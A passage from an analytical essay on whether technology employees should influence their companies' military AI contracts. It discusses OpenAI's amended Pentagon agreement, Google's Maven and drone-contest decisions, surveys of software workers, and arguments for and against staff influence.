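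The product had also changed, from a custom project to access to existing models. Google's spokesperson defended the 2026 deal by saying that providing this access stopped short of developing bespoke models for the Pentagon. Engineers who objected to Maven could refuse to work on it. Those who objected to the classified deal had little work to withhold unless they stopped improving Gemini altogether. Belfield had described employees as possible "veto players", people whose agreement a change requires, but that description fits a custom project much better than the sale of an existing product.

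### OpenAI's renegotiation

OpenAI reached its Pentagon deal on Friday 27 February 2026 and published part of the contract the next day. The following Monday it announced additional terms, which appear with the original ones in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

| Subject | Original terms | After the amendment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | No change |
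| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, in line with existing law | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned in the published text | The ban includes deliberate tracking with such data |
| Military intelligence agencies | Not excluded in the published text | The Pentagon affirmed that they would not use the services without a new agreement |
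| Autonomous weapons | The AI may not independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |

The clause on purchased data was a gain for the critics, who had worried about the government lawfully buying data from brokers. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the new surveillance language a significant improvement but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons. The weapons clause still depends on what the Pentagon's own policy requires.

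The surveillance terms have gaps too. They protect only "U.S. persons and nationals", and the Pentagon could argue that any surveillance was unintentional. The two clauses OpenAI published do not mention intelligence agencies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the contract excludes them. The parties had reportedly not yet signed the revised agreement on 3 March, the day after the announcement (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns*, 2026).

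OpenAI's employees contributed to the pressure. Many had signed the February letter supporting Anthropic's red lines. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote in a public post that the deal had not been worth making, and Nolan reported that the post got almost half a million views. Staff and outside analysts asked for independent lawyers to review the full contract and share their analysis with concerned employees.

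Customers were protesting at the same time. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store, and ChatGPT uninstalls rose 295 percent from one day to the next, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* (2026). That figure does not show what share of users left. In a memo to staff, Sam Altman regretted that the deal had been rushed and looked opportunistic, which could have been a response to employees or to customers. Outside pressure also preceded Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit, so it is similarly hard to tell how much employees influenced that decision.

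Caitlin Kalinowski announced her resignation on 7 March, five days after the amendment, so her resignation did not cause it. Early reports called her OpenAI's head of robotics, but The Decoder (2026) later corrected this because other people led the robotics and consumer hardware divisions.

The Pentagon also had to agree to any change. OpenAI said the department already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to carry it out, so the Pentagon may have given up little by accepting the new clauses. Yet Anthropic had reportedly sought similar guarantees without success. The Pentagon may have found OpenAI's wording easier to accept, or may have been more flexible because it had just ordered Anthropic's removal and needed another supplier. Employee and customer pressure probably persuaded OpenAI to ask for better terms, but it cannot explain why the Pentagon agreed.

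### Google's withdrawal from a drone contest

Google also withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest on 11 February 2026, although its proposal had been successful. The contest was for technology to control drone swarms by voice. Google's decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

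Google's official reason for dropping out was a lack of "resourcing". UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* reports that a spokesperson later said the company wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective, and did not answer questions about an ethics review. Both reasons could be true. Later stages of the contest involved sharing information about targets and controlling drones from "launch to termination", so reviewers had specific military uses to assess.

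There is no evidence that a staff campaign caused the withdrawal. Google left about two weeks before employees began signing the February letter, and it is unclear how many people at the company knew about its entry. The 2018 protests may have contributed indirectly if they made Google's ethics reviews stricter, but the reporting does not link them to the decision. Some employees working on the project were disappointed by the withdrawal.

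### What studies of technology workers have found

Research on technology workers mostly predates the 2026 disputes. In *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software workers and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns they had identified themselves, which ranged from simple bugs to military work and surveillance. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, partly because of fear for their jobs and their employers' incentives. The sample cannot show how common these obstacles are across the industry.

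A later survey, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), asked software practitioners who had noticed ethical issues in their products how their workplaces responded:

- 75 of 123, or 61 percent, felt that their opinions on these issues were valued.
- 30 of 121, or 25 percent, rarely or never felt able to intervene.
- 23 of 122, or 19 percent, rarely or never shared their views with more senior colleagues.

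These results are less bleak than the interviews might suggest. But respondents were describing software problems in general, and a manager who welcomes advice about a product's privacy settings may still reject an objection to working with a particular customer.

Belfield cites a small British survey from 2019, when AI was a smaller and more specialised field. In it, 16 percent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all technology workers. Belfield also argues that companies selling to the public are more vulnerable to protest than those that depend on a few large clients. OpenAI's experience fits this prediction well, since its customers could cancel or delete ChatGPT immediately.

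Newer work has not settled how much influence employees have. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that AI workers can shape their companies' role in international conflicts, but still relies on Belfield's analysis and the Maven case. None of these studies estimates how often staff pressure changes a contract. An estimate would require a list of disputed contracts that includes the ones where employees failed or never organised.

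### Whether employees should have this influence

Opponents of employee influence over contracts can argue that choosing customers is management's job. Directors and shareholders can replace executives who choose badly, whereas petition signers answer to no one for the consequences. This is a good argument against giving staff a formal veto, but a weaker one against petitions and resignations, because executives still make the final decision. Greene ended Google's role in Maven, and Altman amended OpenAI's deal, because they judged that doing so was better for their companies.

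Another argument is that companies should defer to elected governments. OpenAI defended its deal partly by saying that AI developers needed to collaborate deeply with "the democratic process". The Pentagon argued that commercial companies should not dictate how it uses their products in wartime, according to The Next Web. Elected leaders have a better claim than engineers to decide whether a country goes to war, but that does not oblige every company to supply them. The demand for "any lawful use" also came from the Defense Secretary rather than a vote in Congress. The argument is stronger when only a few companies can provide a capability, because their employees could then block a policy that voters support.

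Colleagues who support the work also have a stake in it. The staff who wanted Google to stay in the drone contest may have believed that better technology would protect soldiers or civilians. *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, an In These Times article that sympathises with the protesters, acknowledges that they are a small fraction of the workforce. Petitioners can therefore speak for themselves, but should not claim to represent all employees.

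In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan describe three grounds on which workers claim a say: the technology affects them, they help to make it, and they know it well. The claim based on knowledge is strongest on technical questions. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google was supplying general-purpose models that nobody had specifically trained or evaluated for military surveillance or weapons. Executives should want to hear that before they sign a contract. But knowing how a model fails does not make someone an expert on whether a military operation is justified.

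An engineer can reasonably refuse, as a matter of conscience, to help build a weapon even if most colleagues and voters approve of it. That is a reason to let the engineer decline the work or leave without punishment, but conscience alone does not entitle the engineer to stop colleagues from doing it.

Employees may have a claim to more when a company changes a promise that was in place when they were hired. Google called its 2018 principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research", and people who joined before it dropped the weapons ban in February 2025 could have relied on that ban when they chose the company. Google also wrote that it was willing to adapt its approach over time, so it had not promised to keep the ban forever. But those employees still have a fair claim to advance notice of such a change, and to other work if they object.

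Employees with more power over contracts could also use it to demand that their company take one. If 1,000 engineers threatened to resign unless Google rejoined the drone contest, they too could cite their expertise and their consciences. Someone who supports employee power over contracts but would want Pichai to ignore these engineers needs a reason based on the contract itself, not only on the right of staff to be heard.
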